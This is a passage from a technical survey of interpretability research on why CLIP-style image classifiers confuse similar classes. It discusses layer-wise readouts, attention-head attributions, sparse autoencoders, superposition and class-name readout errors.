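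They also tested a case in which the cause of the overtaking was known. A backdoor planted in a version of VGG-16 made the network answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a picture. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time. Accuracy then fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the end. In most of these pictures, the wrong class took over in roughly the last quarter of the network. Overtaking can therefore happen late in a network, and internal classifiers can detect it. Even here, the earlier layers may have contained information about the square that their classifiers didn't use.

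### Do fine classes come last?

One explanation for late confusion between classes is that a network detects simple features first and determines the exact class only near the end. Similar classes would then stay close together until the last few layers. Good evidence supports this order of processing, but it is too coarse to show that the order causes errors.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) assigned words to single neurons in four Base-size vision transformers, including CLIP. For each neuron, they found the images that activated it most, from a set of about 113,000, and used a CLIP model to pick the best-matching word from the 20,000 most common English words. They analysed only the neurons whose word matched better than the layer's average, which left a little over 300 of the 768 neurons in each layer.

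In all four models, most of the named neurons in the first layer responded to colours. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, plants and animals dominated the late layers. The neurons' labels used fewer than 100 different words in the early layers and about twice as many in the late ones. In the first layer of the supervised model, 19 neurons were labelled "green", whereas a word in a late layer usually labelled only one or two.

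These categories can't separate recognizing a dog from recognizing its breed. Elephants, mushrooms and plants all fall into one category, and a list of common words probably contains few breed names. Because a CLIP model supplies the words, the labels may also miss distinctions that CLIP makes poorly. Information spread over many neurons wouldn't appear in the results.

Some examples from single photos show the path to a specific class in more detail. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced features that contribute to CLIP's answers. For a mobile phone, the features represented uniform blue at layer 3, a keypad at layer 6, a device with buttons at layer 7 and a communication device at layers 9 and 10. For a tennis ball, they represented texture at layers 2 and 3, a round object at layer 5 and a ball at layers 7 and 8. In Joseph's supervised model, the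 scores for a tabby cat and a collie began to separate from the score for "banana" at the eighth layer.

Joseph's cat photo is closer to a look-alike confusion. The model first classified it as "dog" and a later layer corrected the mistake, so a late decision isn't a fault in itself. If the model separates fine classes last, similar breeds should stay nearly tied until the late layers even in photos it labels correctly. This order can explain why the tie breaks late, but not why the wrong breed sometimes wins.

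The details that separate similar classes are also often simple, such as the colour of a bird's wing bar or the length of a corgi's tail. The early layers may detect such a detail long before the network uses it to choose between the classes. If a layer in between loses the detail, the error could still surface only in a late layer, as in the earlier example of the missing tail.

Colour may matter for telling similar classes apart. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the models further to distinguish 200 bird species, the average share of colour neurons rose. In CLIP, the share of neurons for plants and animals in the late layers also rose sharply, while it hardly changed in the supervised model and DINOv2. Afterwards, CLIP reached 80% accuracy on the birds, against 84% for the supervised model and 87% for DINOv2. They suggest that the other two models could already distinguish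 animals fairly well and that CLIP had more to learn. If so, CLIP may confuse similar birds because its late layers had few features for separating them, and the right species may never have led at any layer. But they didn't trace any misclassified bird through the layers.

### What the nearest CLIP measurements show

Writing on a photo can make CLIP mislabel it, for example by classifying a cat as a goose when the word "goose" is written on the photo. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied such errors by writing the name of a wrong class at a random place on photos from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer of several OpenCLIP models, from Base size to the much larger bigG. One probe was trained to identify the object in the photo, and the other to identify the class written on it.

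The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the layers. The probe for the written class did poorly in the first half of the layers, then improved sharply in the second half and was over 99% accurate at the last layer of every model. This improvement began only after layers with attention heads that attend strongly to text. Liu, Ye and colleagues have since traced the same kind of error to particular heads in five CLIP models (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, 2026).

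This is what one would expect if the object's class led first and the written class overtook it late, but it doesn't measure the crossover. The two probes measure different things, so both can be accurate for the same photo at the same layer. Whether "goose" beats "cat" depends on how much more similar the image embedding is to one class's text embedding than to the other's, and Hufe and colleagues didn't track that margin through the layers.

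Their probes also improved after attention blocks and tended to get worse after MLP blocks. This is compatible with the finding by Vilas and colleagues that late MLP blocks promote the right class in supervised models. A probe measures how easily it can separate all the classes, and a block can raise the right class's score while making the activations as a whole harder to separate. The two studies also used models that differ in design and training.

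Written words take effect in late layers, but this may not generalize to confusion between two breeds of corgi. A word adds evidence unrelated to the animal, and CLIP has to recognize the word before it can affect the label. A misclassified Pembroke usually has no such added evidence. Its coat, ears and missing tail may influence both breeds' scores from the early layers on.

*Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) also gives reason to doubt readings of CLIP's middle layers that rely on class names. The researchers gave the image encoder of a CLIP-style model with about a billion parameters both photos of objects and pictures of the objects' names, such as the printed word "horse". At each layer, they trained a probe on one kind of picture and tested it on the other, so it could succeed only if the layer represented a horse and the word "horse" in similar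 ways.

Probes trained and tested on photos began to improve steeply at about 40% of the model's depth, and probes trained and tested on printed words at about 60%. Probes trained on one and tested on the other improved noticeably only after 90%. In a model with 32 layers, these depths are roughly layers 13, 19 and 29. A second test compared the model's activations for each photo with those for its printed name and for an unrelated word that differs by one letter, such as "house" for "horse". In the early and middle layers, the photo's activations were about equally similar to those for both words. They became clearly more similar to those for the right word only in the deepest layers.

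The logit lens compares the image with the text encoder's output rather than with printed words, so these percentages may not apply to it. If they roughly do, the lens margins in most of CLIP's layers could be close to meaningless, even where the object is easy to recognise from the image. The crossover would then tend to appear in the last tenth of the network for any error, because that is where the margins start to be meaningful. A probe trained on photos of the two breeds wouldn't depend on the match with language, so it could help distinguish a real late reversal from this artefact.

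The missing study could use existing techniques. It could take Pembroke photos with carefully checked labels, some that CLIP classifies correctly and some that it misclassifies as Cardigans, and record the lens margin and the output of a two-breed probe at every layer. Repeating the measurements on Cardigan photos would show whether CLIP has a general bias towards one breed. SigLIP has no class token, so a researcher would have to pass each layer's patch tokens through the model's final pooling layer. That pooling layer was trained only on patch tokens from the last transformer layer, so readings from earlier layers might be even less reliable than those from CLIP's class token.

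## Which parts of the network push an image toward the wrong class?

In the CLIP-style models researchers have analysed, the attention heads in the last four layers account for most of the direct effect on the predicted label. A mistake therefore tends to show up in those heads, even if it began in an earlier layer. Researchers can calculate how strongly each head pushes an image toward the wrong class, and can sometimes identify which visual feature it passes on. But most of the worked examples for CLIP explain correct answers or errors caused by backgrounds, and the best-known analysis tracing a single mistake seems to come from a different kind of network.

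### Splitting the score

CLIP's final class token is its starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. Gandelsman and colleagues carried this split down to single patches. For each patch, an attention head multiplies the incoming patch token by the head's own matrix and weights the result by the class token's attention to that patch. The part of the image embedding that comes from one patch through one head is therefore

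contribution = P · (attention weight × W · z)

where z is the normalised patch token entering the layer, W is the head's matrix and P is the projection into the space shared with text. A ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 197 tokens, which makes 28,368 such vectors, plus one for each MLP block and one for the starting class token. Adding them up over patches gives the contribution of a head, and adding them up over heads and layers gives the contribution of a patch.

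The last layer normalisation complicates this, because it comes between the sum and the projection:

LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x − mean) / spread + β

Gandelsman and colleagues run the photo through the model once, record the mean and the spread, and treat both as fixed numbers. The normalisation then multiplies every contribution by γ/spread and adds β − γ × mean/spread, where γ and β are the learned scale and offset. The researchers build the multiplication into P and divide the added term equally among all the head-and-patch terms.

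Dividing the offset equally among the heads is only a convention. If the offset favours the Cardigan corgi by 0.4 points, the 96 heads in the first eight layers of a Base model are assigned two-thirds of that, or about 0.27 points, even if their own outputs favour neither breed. A researcher comparing early and late layers could avoid this by listing the offset separately.

A contribution's effect on the choice between two classes is

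push toward the wrong class = scale × contribution · (wrong text embedding − right text embedding) / length of the image embedding

The pushes add up to the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, which is the margin with its sign reversed.

Applied to patches, the same calculation maps the regions that favour one name over another. Gandelsman and colleagues made such maps by subtracting one description's map from another's. An ape's face that supports "siamang" and "chimpanzee" equally would cancel out in these maps, but not in those by Agarwal and colleagues.

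Such maps also avoid the inversion that Schaffer and colleagues found in direct readings of CLIP's patch tokens. Gandelsman and colleagues used their single-class maps to outline the objects in 4,276 ImageNet photos and labeled 75.2% of the pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best older method.

### A mistake in numbers

Suppose a 12-layer model labels a photo of a Pembroke corgi as a Cardigan. In this invented example, the first column shows how strongly each part of the network pushes the photo toward "Cardigan", and the second shows the same pushes averaged over Pembroke photos that the model labels correctly.

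| Part of the network | This photo | Correctly labelled Pembrokes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, layer 9 | −0.4 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Head B, layer 10 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Head C, layer 12 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Everything else | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Total | +1.0 | −0.6 | +1.6 |

Head A is unusual in this photo because it pushes toward the Pembroke by only 0.4 points, compared with its normal 1.5. Ranking the heads by their push toward the wrong class would still put head A last. Head C supplies +0.9 of the final +1.0 toward the Cardigan, but it pushes almost as far in that direction in photos that the model gets right. It may respond to something that all corgis share and that fits the name "Cardigan Welsh corgi" slightly better.

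Removing head C's contribution wouldn't correct the label either. The rest still adds up to +0.1, so the Cardigan would stay narrowly ahead. (The exact figure would differ a little, because removing a contribution also changes the spread in the normalisation.)

The error may have begun before head A. The head's output depends on its attention weights and the patch tokens it receives, and earlier layers determine both. If those layers failed to pass on information about the missing tail, head A could be working as it does on every other photo.

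### Why the last layers stand out

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which blocks matter most directly in three OpenCLIP models by replacing blocks' direct contributions with their averages over the ImageNet validation photos. This removes whatever a block adds about the particular photo. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the contributions of all attention layers except the last four, but it fell drastically when they replaced those of the last four as well. Replacing the contributions of all the MLP blocks lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14.

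The replacement changed only what each block adds to the final sum. Later blocks still received the real outputs of the earlier ones, so the test shows that the early layers affect the label mainly by changing the input to the late heads, not that the model could work without them. This is true of right and wrong answers alike, so almost any error, even one that began in layer 4, would probably produce a strong push toward the wrong label, such as "Cardigan", in layer 11 or 12.

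Replacing the MLP blocks' output with its average lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, but this may understate their role when the classes are similar. At least 3.2% of the photos lost their correct label, and those with small margins were presumably the most vulnerable. The test also keeps the blocks' average contribution. If they added half a point to "Cardigan" in every photo, that bias would remain, and accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

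Vilas and colleagues found that late MLP blocks noticeably promoted the right class in the supervised models they studied. The two studies used different measures, but their contrasting results are a reason not to assume that the same blocks determine the label in both kinds of model.

### What do the heads respond to?

Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm, TextSpan, to describe a head's role in words. It starts with 3,498 general image descriptions generated with ChatGPT and picks the one whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across photos. It then removes that direction and repeats the search. In ViT-L/14, the top descriptions for one head in the second-to-last layer all described shapes, such as "A semicircular arch". Other heads specialised in colours, letters, animals, or the number of objects.

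Not all heads have such a clear role. The top descriptions for one such head include a wood carving, a photo from Spain, a preschool teacher and a breeze. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no single role, may respond to something missing from the list of candidate descriptions, or may make sense only in combination with other heads.

The descriptions capture most of what the late heads contribute. Keeping only the part of each late head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and setting everything else to its average, gave an accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. But the descriptions are too general to explain a confusion between breeds. If a head's top description is "An image with dogs", we can't tell from it whether the head responds differently to two kinds of corgi. A list of ear shapes, coat colours and tail lengths would be more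 useful for that.

Gandelsman and colleagues showed that, in errors caused by backgrounds, particular heads push the image toward the wrong class. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite images that show water birds and land birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. They replaced the direct contributions of heads whose descriptions concerned places or positions with averages. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to only 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the choice of heads mattered. The gain in ViT-H/14 was much smaller, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

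This works because the background and the bird are processed partly by different heads. But the features that distinguish two similar breeds may well be processed by the same heads.

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested whether heads with a clear role matter more than others. They took five TextSpan descriptions for each head, had ChatGPT name the concept they share, and counted how many of the five fit that concept according to three language models. Switching off the heads that scored five out of five lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off the heads that scored zero or one lowered it only to 65.4%.

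The results differed on the Oxford pets dataset, which consists of cat and dog breeds. In the same model, switching off the consistent heads lowered accuracy only from 52.7% to 49.1%, and in both ViT-L/14 models it raised accuracy slightly. A fourth model, ViT-B/16 trained on the public LAION data, lost about 17 points, but it lost almost as many when the researchers switched off the inconsistent heads. Heads with one easily named concept thus seem less important for telling breeds apart than for recognizing broader categories. However, the starting accuracies on pets were low, and the researchers removed whole heads, so the effects also include changes to later layers.

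### What happens when the heads get different weights?

If some heads support the right class but others outweigh them, changing their relative weights should correct some mistakes. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten image sets in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*. They kept the direct contributions of only 5% of the heads in a Large OpenCLIP model, about 19 of 384, and discarded those of all other heads and all MLP blocks. Average accuracy was 73% when the heads were selected using labelled photos and 33% when they were random, compared with 70% for the full model.

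They then used labelled photos from each set to learn a separate weight for every head:

| Image set | Original model | With learned head weights |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photos of land use (EuroSAT) | 64% | 95% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 41% | 70% |
| Textures (DTD) | 63% | 69% |
| Car models (Cars) | 93% | 93% |
| Average of all ten | 70% | 84% |

On the satellite photos, the heads' outputs already contained enough information to correct most of the errors, but the original sum obscured it by weighting all the heads equally. In such cases, looking for a layer that lost the information would be a mistake.

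Of these datasets, the one of car models comes closest to testing similar classes, and the new weights didn't change its accuracy at two decimal places. ResiDual, a more flexible version of the method, sets a separate weight for each main direction in which a block's output varies. It reached 94%, as did a linear map trained on the final embedding. The remaining errors may involve details that never reach the late heads in a usable form, but some could come from faulty labels or ambiguous photos. In BLIP, another image-text model, learned head weights did raise accuracy on cars, from 72% to 77%.

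ResiDual's results on house numbers show that adding contributions together can hide information. A linear map on the final embedding reached 75%, while adjusting the contributions before adding them reached 86%. Suppose one head adds +1 along some direction when it detects the digit 3, and another adds between −2 and +2 along the same direction depending on the colour of the wall. The two effects can't be separated once they are added, but reducing the second head's weight beforehand reveals the digit.

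### Sparse autoencoders

A single head can carry many visual features at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a token as a small number of active features from a long list and then rebuilds the token from them. In the version used by *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, this takes two steps:

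features = TopK(W_enc · (x − b))

rebuilt token = W_dec · features + b

Here x is the original token, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and b to make the rebuilt token as close as possible to x. Each feature corresponds to one direction in the token. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the photos and patches in which it is most active.

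In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the 768-number tokens at layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16. Some features responded to a dog's nose or to yellow flowers, and one to the printed word "milk". They then examined a method that adapts CLIP to a new set of classes by training a few extra tokens in both encoders. Most of the improvement came from linking existing features to the classes differently, and little came from activating additional features. If the same is true when CLIP confuses look-alike classes, layer 11 may often contain a useful feature that the original model fails to link to the right class name.

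A feature can be active in a different part of the image from the part that triggered it. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, found a feature in layer 22 of a CLIP ViT-L/14 that was active on seemingly arbitrary patches. When they traced its activity back to the pixels, they found that it responded to the number three, whether as three round objects, two dogs and a person, or the digit 3 on a ball. Such features were rare in early layers and more common in late ones, where attention has mixed information from the whole image. So if a "long tail" feature is active on the rear of a tailless corgi, the pixels that triggered it may be elsewhere in the photo.

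The rebuilt token also never exactly matches the original. The study of the residual replacement model accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variation unexplained. The difference between two breeds can be a tiny part of an image's representation, so the rebuilt token could lose it and still look accurate overall.

### Tracing features between layers

The residual replacement model connects the features of different layers into a circuit, a small network of features that accounts for most of a class's score. The search runs backwards. It first selects the features in the last layer that contribute most to the class, then the features in the layer before that most affect the selected ones, and so on down to the first layer. The strength of a link is

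importance of feature u for the class through feature d = (effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − typical value of u)

The two effects are gradients, so the method estimates what replacing u would do without replacing it, a shortcut called attribution patching. It also averages each feature over all the tokens, which saves computation but discards information about where in the photo the feature was active.

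To check the circuits, the researchers kept only the selected features, set all others to their typical values and measured how much of the class score remained. For CLIP ViT-B/16, an average of 82.3% remained across circuits of different sizes, compared with 27.0% for randomly selected features.

One of the CLIP circuits shows how the model recognises an oscilloscope. The features in the early layers respond mostly to the background. A feature at layer 7 responds to devices with buttons, and features at layer 8 respond to the instrument's display and body. A feature at layer 9 responds to a red line and contributes to a feature for wires at layer 10. The circuit ends with a feature for oscilloscopes, also at layer 10.

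The button feature at layer 7 also appears in the circuit for a mobile phone. It supports both the phone and oscilloscope labels, so it may do little to decide between them. The method wouldn't reveal this, because it measures a feature's effect on the class score relative to the average of all classes. A feature that distinguishes electronic devices from birds and fruit gets a high value even if it supports both labels equally. For the same reason, a circuit for "Cardigan" might consist mostly of features that all corgis share. To explain a confusion, a researcher would have to trace the wrong class's score minus the right class's score instead, which the method allows because the target can be any quantity computed from the network.

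In a supervised ViT-B/16, the circuits also contained features that could plausibly cause mistakes. The feature for freight cars drew on features for containers and wheels, but also on one for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. After the researchers switched off the graffiti feature and a similar one for each of six other classes, the model became better at telling photos of the real objects from photos that showed only the misleading cue.

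### A tiger cat labelled as a boxer

Kim and colleagues traced an actual mistake, in which a network labelled a tiger cat as a boxer dog. They collected 50,000 activation vectors per layer, each from one position in one photo, and sorted them into clusters. They treated the centre of each cluster as a concept, instead of using a sparse autoencoder to find concepts. They then described the misclassified photo's activations as combinations of these concepts and estimated how much each concept contributed to those in later layers. This produced a graph of concepts from the early layers to the class scores.

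The graph for this photo shows two competing routes. One starts in the lower half of the picture, passes through concepts such as striped feline legs and a striped cat face, and supports "tiger cat". The other starts in the upper half, passes through concepts associated with boxers, and outweighs the first in the final prediction.

The example probably doesn't come from CLIP or any other vision transformer. Kim and colleagues don't name the model that made the mistake, but they test the graph method on ResNet50, a supervised convolutional network, and use the same model for their main example graph. CLIP appears in a separate part of the paper, on sparse autoencoders.

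The evidence for the two labels came from different halves of the picture, whereas in a confusion between two corgi breeds, it comes from the same ears, coat and tail. The "tiger cat" label may also be unreliable, since it is among ImageNet's worst-defined classes.

It is also uncertain how closely the graph reflects the network's computation. Across the layers for which Kim and colleagues report figures, reconstructing the vectors from concepts left errors 37% to 69% as long as the original vectors. The sparse autoencoders they tried did worse in most layers, with errors longer than the vectors themselves, so replacing the vectors with zeros would have been more accurate. When they tested the links by removing concepts one at a time in 100 photos, the concepts with the strongest estimated links affected the later layers most. But they didn't test whether removing the boxer route would restore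 "tiger cat", and they describe the graphs as plausible explanations rather than proof of cause.

### Does the network pack too many concepts together?

A more general explanation for mistakes is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space with 768 dimensions has only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. Concepts stored in these directions interfere slightly. For example, if the direction for a Cardigan corgi's ears has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for a brass lamp, a lamp of strength 5 adds 0.5 to the reading for the ears. When the margin between two breeds is small, that could be enough to change the predicted breed.

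In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) attribute some of CLIP's failures to superposition, particularly mixing up which colour belongs to which shape. They showed CLIP ViT-L/14 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes and looked for neurons that respond to only a few properties. One in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. They then scored every pair of properties for superposition. They found that pairs with higher scores tended to lie closer together in CLIP's embeddings and to be confused more often, but they call the correlation weak.

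Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how much two properties share neurons. It takes the fraction of each neuron's response that goes to each of the two properties and adds up these fractions over 1,000 neurons. Suppose there are only two neurons. If one responds only to red and the other only to squares, the score for red and square is 1 + 1 = 2. If both respond half to red and half to squares, the score is again 2, even though the properties share neurons only in the second case. The correlation therefore can't show that shared neurons cause the confusion.

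The paper's evidence on similar classes is even weaker. In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's embeddings for small photos, the groups for dogs, cats, horses and deer partly overlapped, which the paper takes as a hint of superposition. But four-legged animals look alike, so their embeddings should lie close together whether or not the network has too few dimensions to represent their features separately.

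*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) rejects superposition as the explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata had helped find the original example, a circuit in the convolutional network InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks this interpretation was wrong, because no later part of the network uses the supposedly hidden car information. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret.

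Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds.

The two views predict different mistakes. Superposition should produce some odd ones, in which an unrelated object such as the lamp changes the predicted class. Broad categories should produce confusions between similar classes, since a small network might have one neuron for corgis in general and little that separates the breeds. Almost half of CLIP's errors on ImageNet involve classes that usually look alike. This fits the second prediction, but such confusions would be common under either view because similar classes also have similar text embeddings and share most of their visible features.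 Both views also predict fewer errors in larger networks, which have more neurons to represent different features.

A more telling test would keep the corgi the same and change objects around it that have no connection to either breed. If the margin shifts, interference is a plausible cause. Another test would compare the features that a sparse autoencoder finds when the classifier confuses the breeds. If one neuron mixes two separately stored breeds, the autoencoder should be able to recover a feature for each. If the layer represents only "corgi", the autoencoder should not find separate breed features, however many features it has.

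Cammarata's evidence doesn't settle whether neurons are good units for analyzing CLIP. The vision results come from InceptionV1. The estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job comes from the language model Qwen3-32B, and it counts positive and negative activations separately. In the residual replacement study of vision transformers, however, 16 non-experts rated sparse autoencoder features as clearly easier to interpret than neurons. In CLIP, circuits built from features also preserved 82.3% of the class score, compared with only 32.4% for circuits built from neurons.

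Part of the disagreement may come from the word "neuron", which usually means a hidden unit in the middle of an MLP block, with its own activation function. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues instead measured the output of the MLP blocks, and the replacement study seems to have used the entries of the residual stream. The network can combine these entries freely, so there is less reason to expect each one to have a distinct meaning. Entries in the residual stream could mix several meanings even if each hidden unit in the MLP blocks had only one, and neither finding would by itself explain why the network classified a particular Pembroke as a Cardigan.

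## Is the mistake in the image encoder or in the text label?

Some of CLIP's mistakes come from the class names alone. ImageNet has one class for the birds called cranes and another for the machines. If a user names both classes "crane", their text embeddings are identical, so CLIP gives them the same score on every photo, however well the image encoder separates birds from machines. Replacing the text embeddings with a classifier trained on photos can remove mistakes like this. For one of OpenAI's CLIP models, this reduces ImageNet errors by about 15%. For newer models, most of the benefit disappears on photos with reliable labels.

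### Keeping the image and changing the classifier

The test keeps the image embedding and replaces the text embeddings with a classifier learned from labelled photos. The classifier can be a linear probe on the image embedding. A simpler option averages the embeddings of each class's photos and picks the class whose average is closest to the image's embedding. A nearest-neighbour classifier picks the most common label among the labelled photos with the most similar embeddings.

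If the learned classifier corrects a label, the embedding probably contained enough evidence for the right class, and the error arose in the comparison with the class names (a readout error). If the classifier repeats the mistake, the encoder is the most likely source.

Neither conclusion is certain. Some corrections happen by chance, so a researcher should also count the photos that go from right to wrong. The classifier can also learn quirks in ImageNet's labels, or a background that happens to go with one breed, from its training photos. An error can persist because the classifier had too few photos, because the label is wrong, or because the photo doesn't show the features that separate the breeds.

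The evidence can also be present in the patch tokens without reaching the image embedding. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a possible case of this with spatial relations. CLIP had to choose between two captions, such as "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup". Its accuracy on one such test was 49.6%, no better than guessing. Without changing the encoder, they then matched each noun to the patches most similar to it and compared the average positions of the two sets of patches. This gave the right caption 90.5% of the time. With unrelated images, accuracy fell to 49.0%, so the method depends on the image.

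Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder retains the direction but the score doesn't reflect it. However, their method takes each patch's position from the image grid, so the patch tokens only need to identify the object at each position. The direction may be missing from the final image embedding. If so, a classifier trained on that embedding would also fail, and the test would place the mistake in the encoder even though the patch tokens contained the answer.

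### Class names against labelled photos

*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of readout on ImageNet. Its nearest-neighbour classifier uses the 7 to 11 most similar training photos. The paper also reports results for a cleaner subset, the roughly 73% of photos whose labels earlier relabelling efforts agreed on.

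| Model | Class names, all photos | Nearest photos, all photos | Class names, cleaner subset | Nearest photos, cleaner subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 77.0% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| SigLIP | 83.0% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 84.6% | 85.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.1% | 86.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |

On all photos, the nearest-neighbour classifier is more accurate than classifying by class name for every model. On the cleaner subset, its lead shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.1 for SigLIP 2 and disappears for OpenCLIP. This is probably because the training photos contain the same labelling faults as the test photos, so a classifier that copies their labels is marked correct when it repeats the faults. The cleaner photos are also easier, which may explain part of the change. For the original CLIP, the nearest-neighbour classifier still leads by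 2.3 points on the cleaner photos, so the class names probably cause some of that model's real errors.

Two readouts with similar overall accuracy can differ widely on individual classes. For SigLIP 2, Volkov and colleagues found many classes in which one readout was 30 to 50 percentage points more accurate than the other. Class names tend to work better than reference photos when members of a class look very different from each other, as wigs do, because a new photo may resemble none of the stored ones. Class names also avoid some labelling errors in the reference photos. ImageNet's "ram" class contains both domestic sheep and wild bighorns, so the nearest neighbour of a bighorn photo can be another bighorn labelled "ram". The photo-based classifier then gets the label wrong, even though the embedding may be fine.

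The wording of the class names also affects accuracy. With the bare class name as the prompt, replacing ImageNet's original names with OpenAI's revised ones raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5%. Averaging over several prompt templates raised it to 85.0%. The image embeddings were the same each time, so the gains came entirely from the changes to the text.

A higher score doesn't always mean better recognition. For the class "polecat", predictions made with the template "a origami {class name}" matched the label for 84% of the photos, compared with only 52% for the next best template. ImageNet contains no origami polecats, and only 32% of the photos in that class are labelled correctly. The origami template probably matched the mislabelled animals better by chance.

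Volkov and colleagues also found that, across several templates and numbers of neighbours, at least one of their readouts matched the label for 95.6% of the photos. This figure depends heavily on the labels, so the remaining 4.4% are not necessarily the encoder's errors. If about 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, as the latest relabelling suggests, at least 7 points of the 95.6% must come from matching wrong labels. Making many attempts per photo also adds some matches by chance. When Volkov and colleagues combined the two readouts using only each one's past precision for the predicted class, accuracy was 86.9%, barely above the 86.6% of the nearest-neighbour classifier alone.

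The number of stored photos affects which errors persist. SigLIP 2's nearest-neighbour accuracy was 46.6% with one photo per class, 73.4% with ten and 82.6% with a hundred. It did not exceed the accuracy of classifying with class names until there were between 250 and 500 photos per class. When a classifier has only a few photos per class, persistent errors are therefore weak evidence against the encoder.

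### Are CLIP's distances between images reliable?

Nearest-neighbour classifiers assume that two images of the same kind have similar embeddings. CLIP's training never compares two images directly, and some researchers think this makes distances between images unreliable. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, call it "highly suboptimal" to use one of CLIP's encoders alone for tasks such as finding similar images, and attribute this to the contrastive loss. In a simple test with cats and dogs, searching with text gave much better results than searching with an image. They also improved image search by converting the query image into an artificial word for the text encoder.

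If the intra-modal misalignment hypothesis is right, an error that persists with a nearest-neighbour classifier may come from the distance measure rather than from missing information. Herzog and Wang (2026) dispute both the argument and the evidence for the hypothesis in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*.

Their reply to the argument uses linear algebra. If an image has a cosine of 0.6 with a single text, its embedding can lie in many places. But in a two-dimensional space with texts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), an image with cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 can only be at (0.6, 0.8). In a space with d dimensions, d texts pointing in independent directions fix the position of every image:

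image embeddings = (inverse of the matrix of text embeddings) × (image-text similarities)

The similarities between images then follow from those between images and texts, so the distances between images aren't arbitrary, but they may not be useful. Training determines the image-text similarities only roughly, and if the text embeddings point in nearly the same direction, small errors in these similarities can cause large errors in the image positions recovered from them.

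The comparisons with other models are more convincing. On the same photos of cats and dogs, image search scored 87.1 with CLIP, 81.8 with DINOv2 and 84.3 with DINOv3, where 100 means the search always ranks animals of the same kind first. The DINO models learn from images alone, so the lack of an image-to-image objective can't explain why they have the same weakness. Herzog and Wang think the task is ambiguous, because a query photo of a cat on a sofa may also match a dog on a sofa.

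They therefore removed much of the information unrelated to class by keeping only the part of each image embedding that lies along the directions in which the text embeddings of ImageNet's class names vary most. Across 13 image sets, this projection raised CLIP ViT-L/14's average search score from 53.7 to 61.3. Converting images into artificial words gave 57.0. For cat and dog breeds, the projection raised the score from 47.2 to 62.7. SigLIP 2, whose training includes an image-to-image objective, improved about as much as SigLIP. The projection worsened results for matching the weather or the time of day, which depends on the information it removes.

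A better classifier can also correct errors without any change to the encoder. Herzog and Wang tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on 11 image datasets, using 16 photos per class and no text. Comparing each photo's embedding with the average embedding of each class gave a mean accuracy of 73.5%. Linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions in which photos of the same class vary a lot, reached 79.5% on the same embeddings. A researcher who used only class averages would therefore blame the encoder for many errors that a better classifier corrects.

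Herzog and Wang claim that the evidence offered for misalignment has other explanations, not that misalignment is impossible. The models they compared also learned from different data, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss. In *Isoclip*, Magistri, Goswami and Mistretta (2026) still see misalignment as a real problem and look for its source in the matrices that map images and texts into the shared space. Under either view, plain cosine similarity between images is a poor test of whether an embedding separates two breeds.

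### Which features support the wrong name?

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) examines single features of CLIP's final class token. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features, of which 64 are active for each image. To estimate how much switching off a feature would change the cosine with a class name, they used attribution patching:

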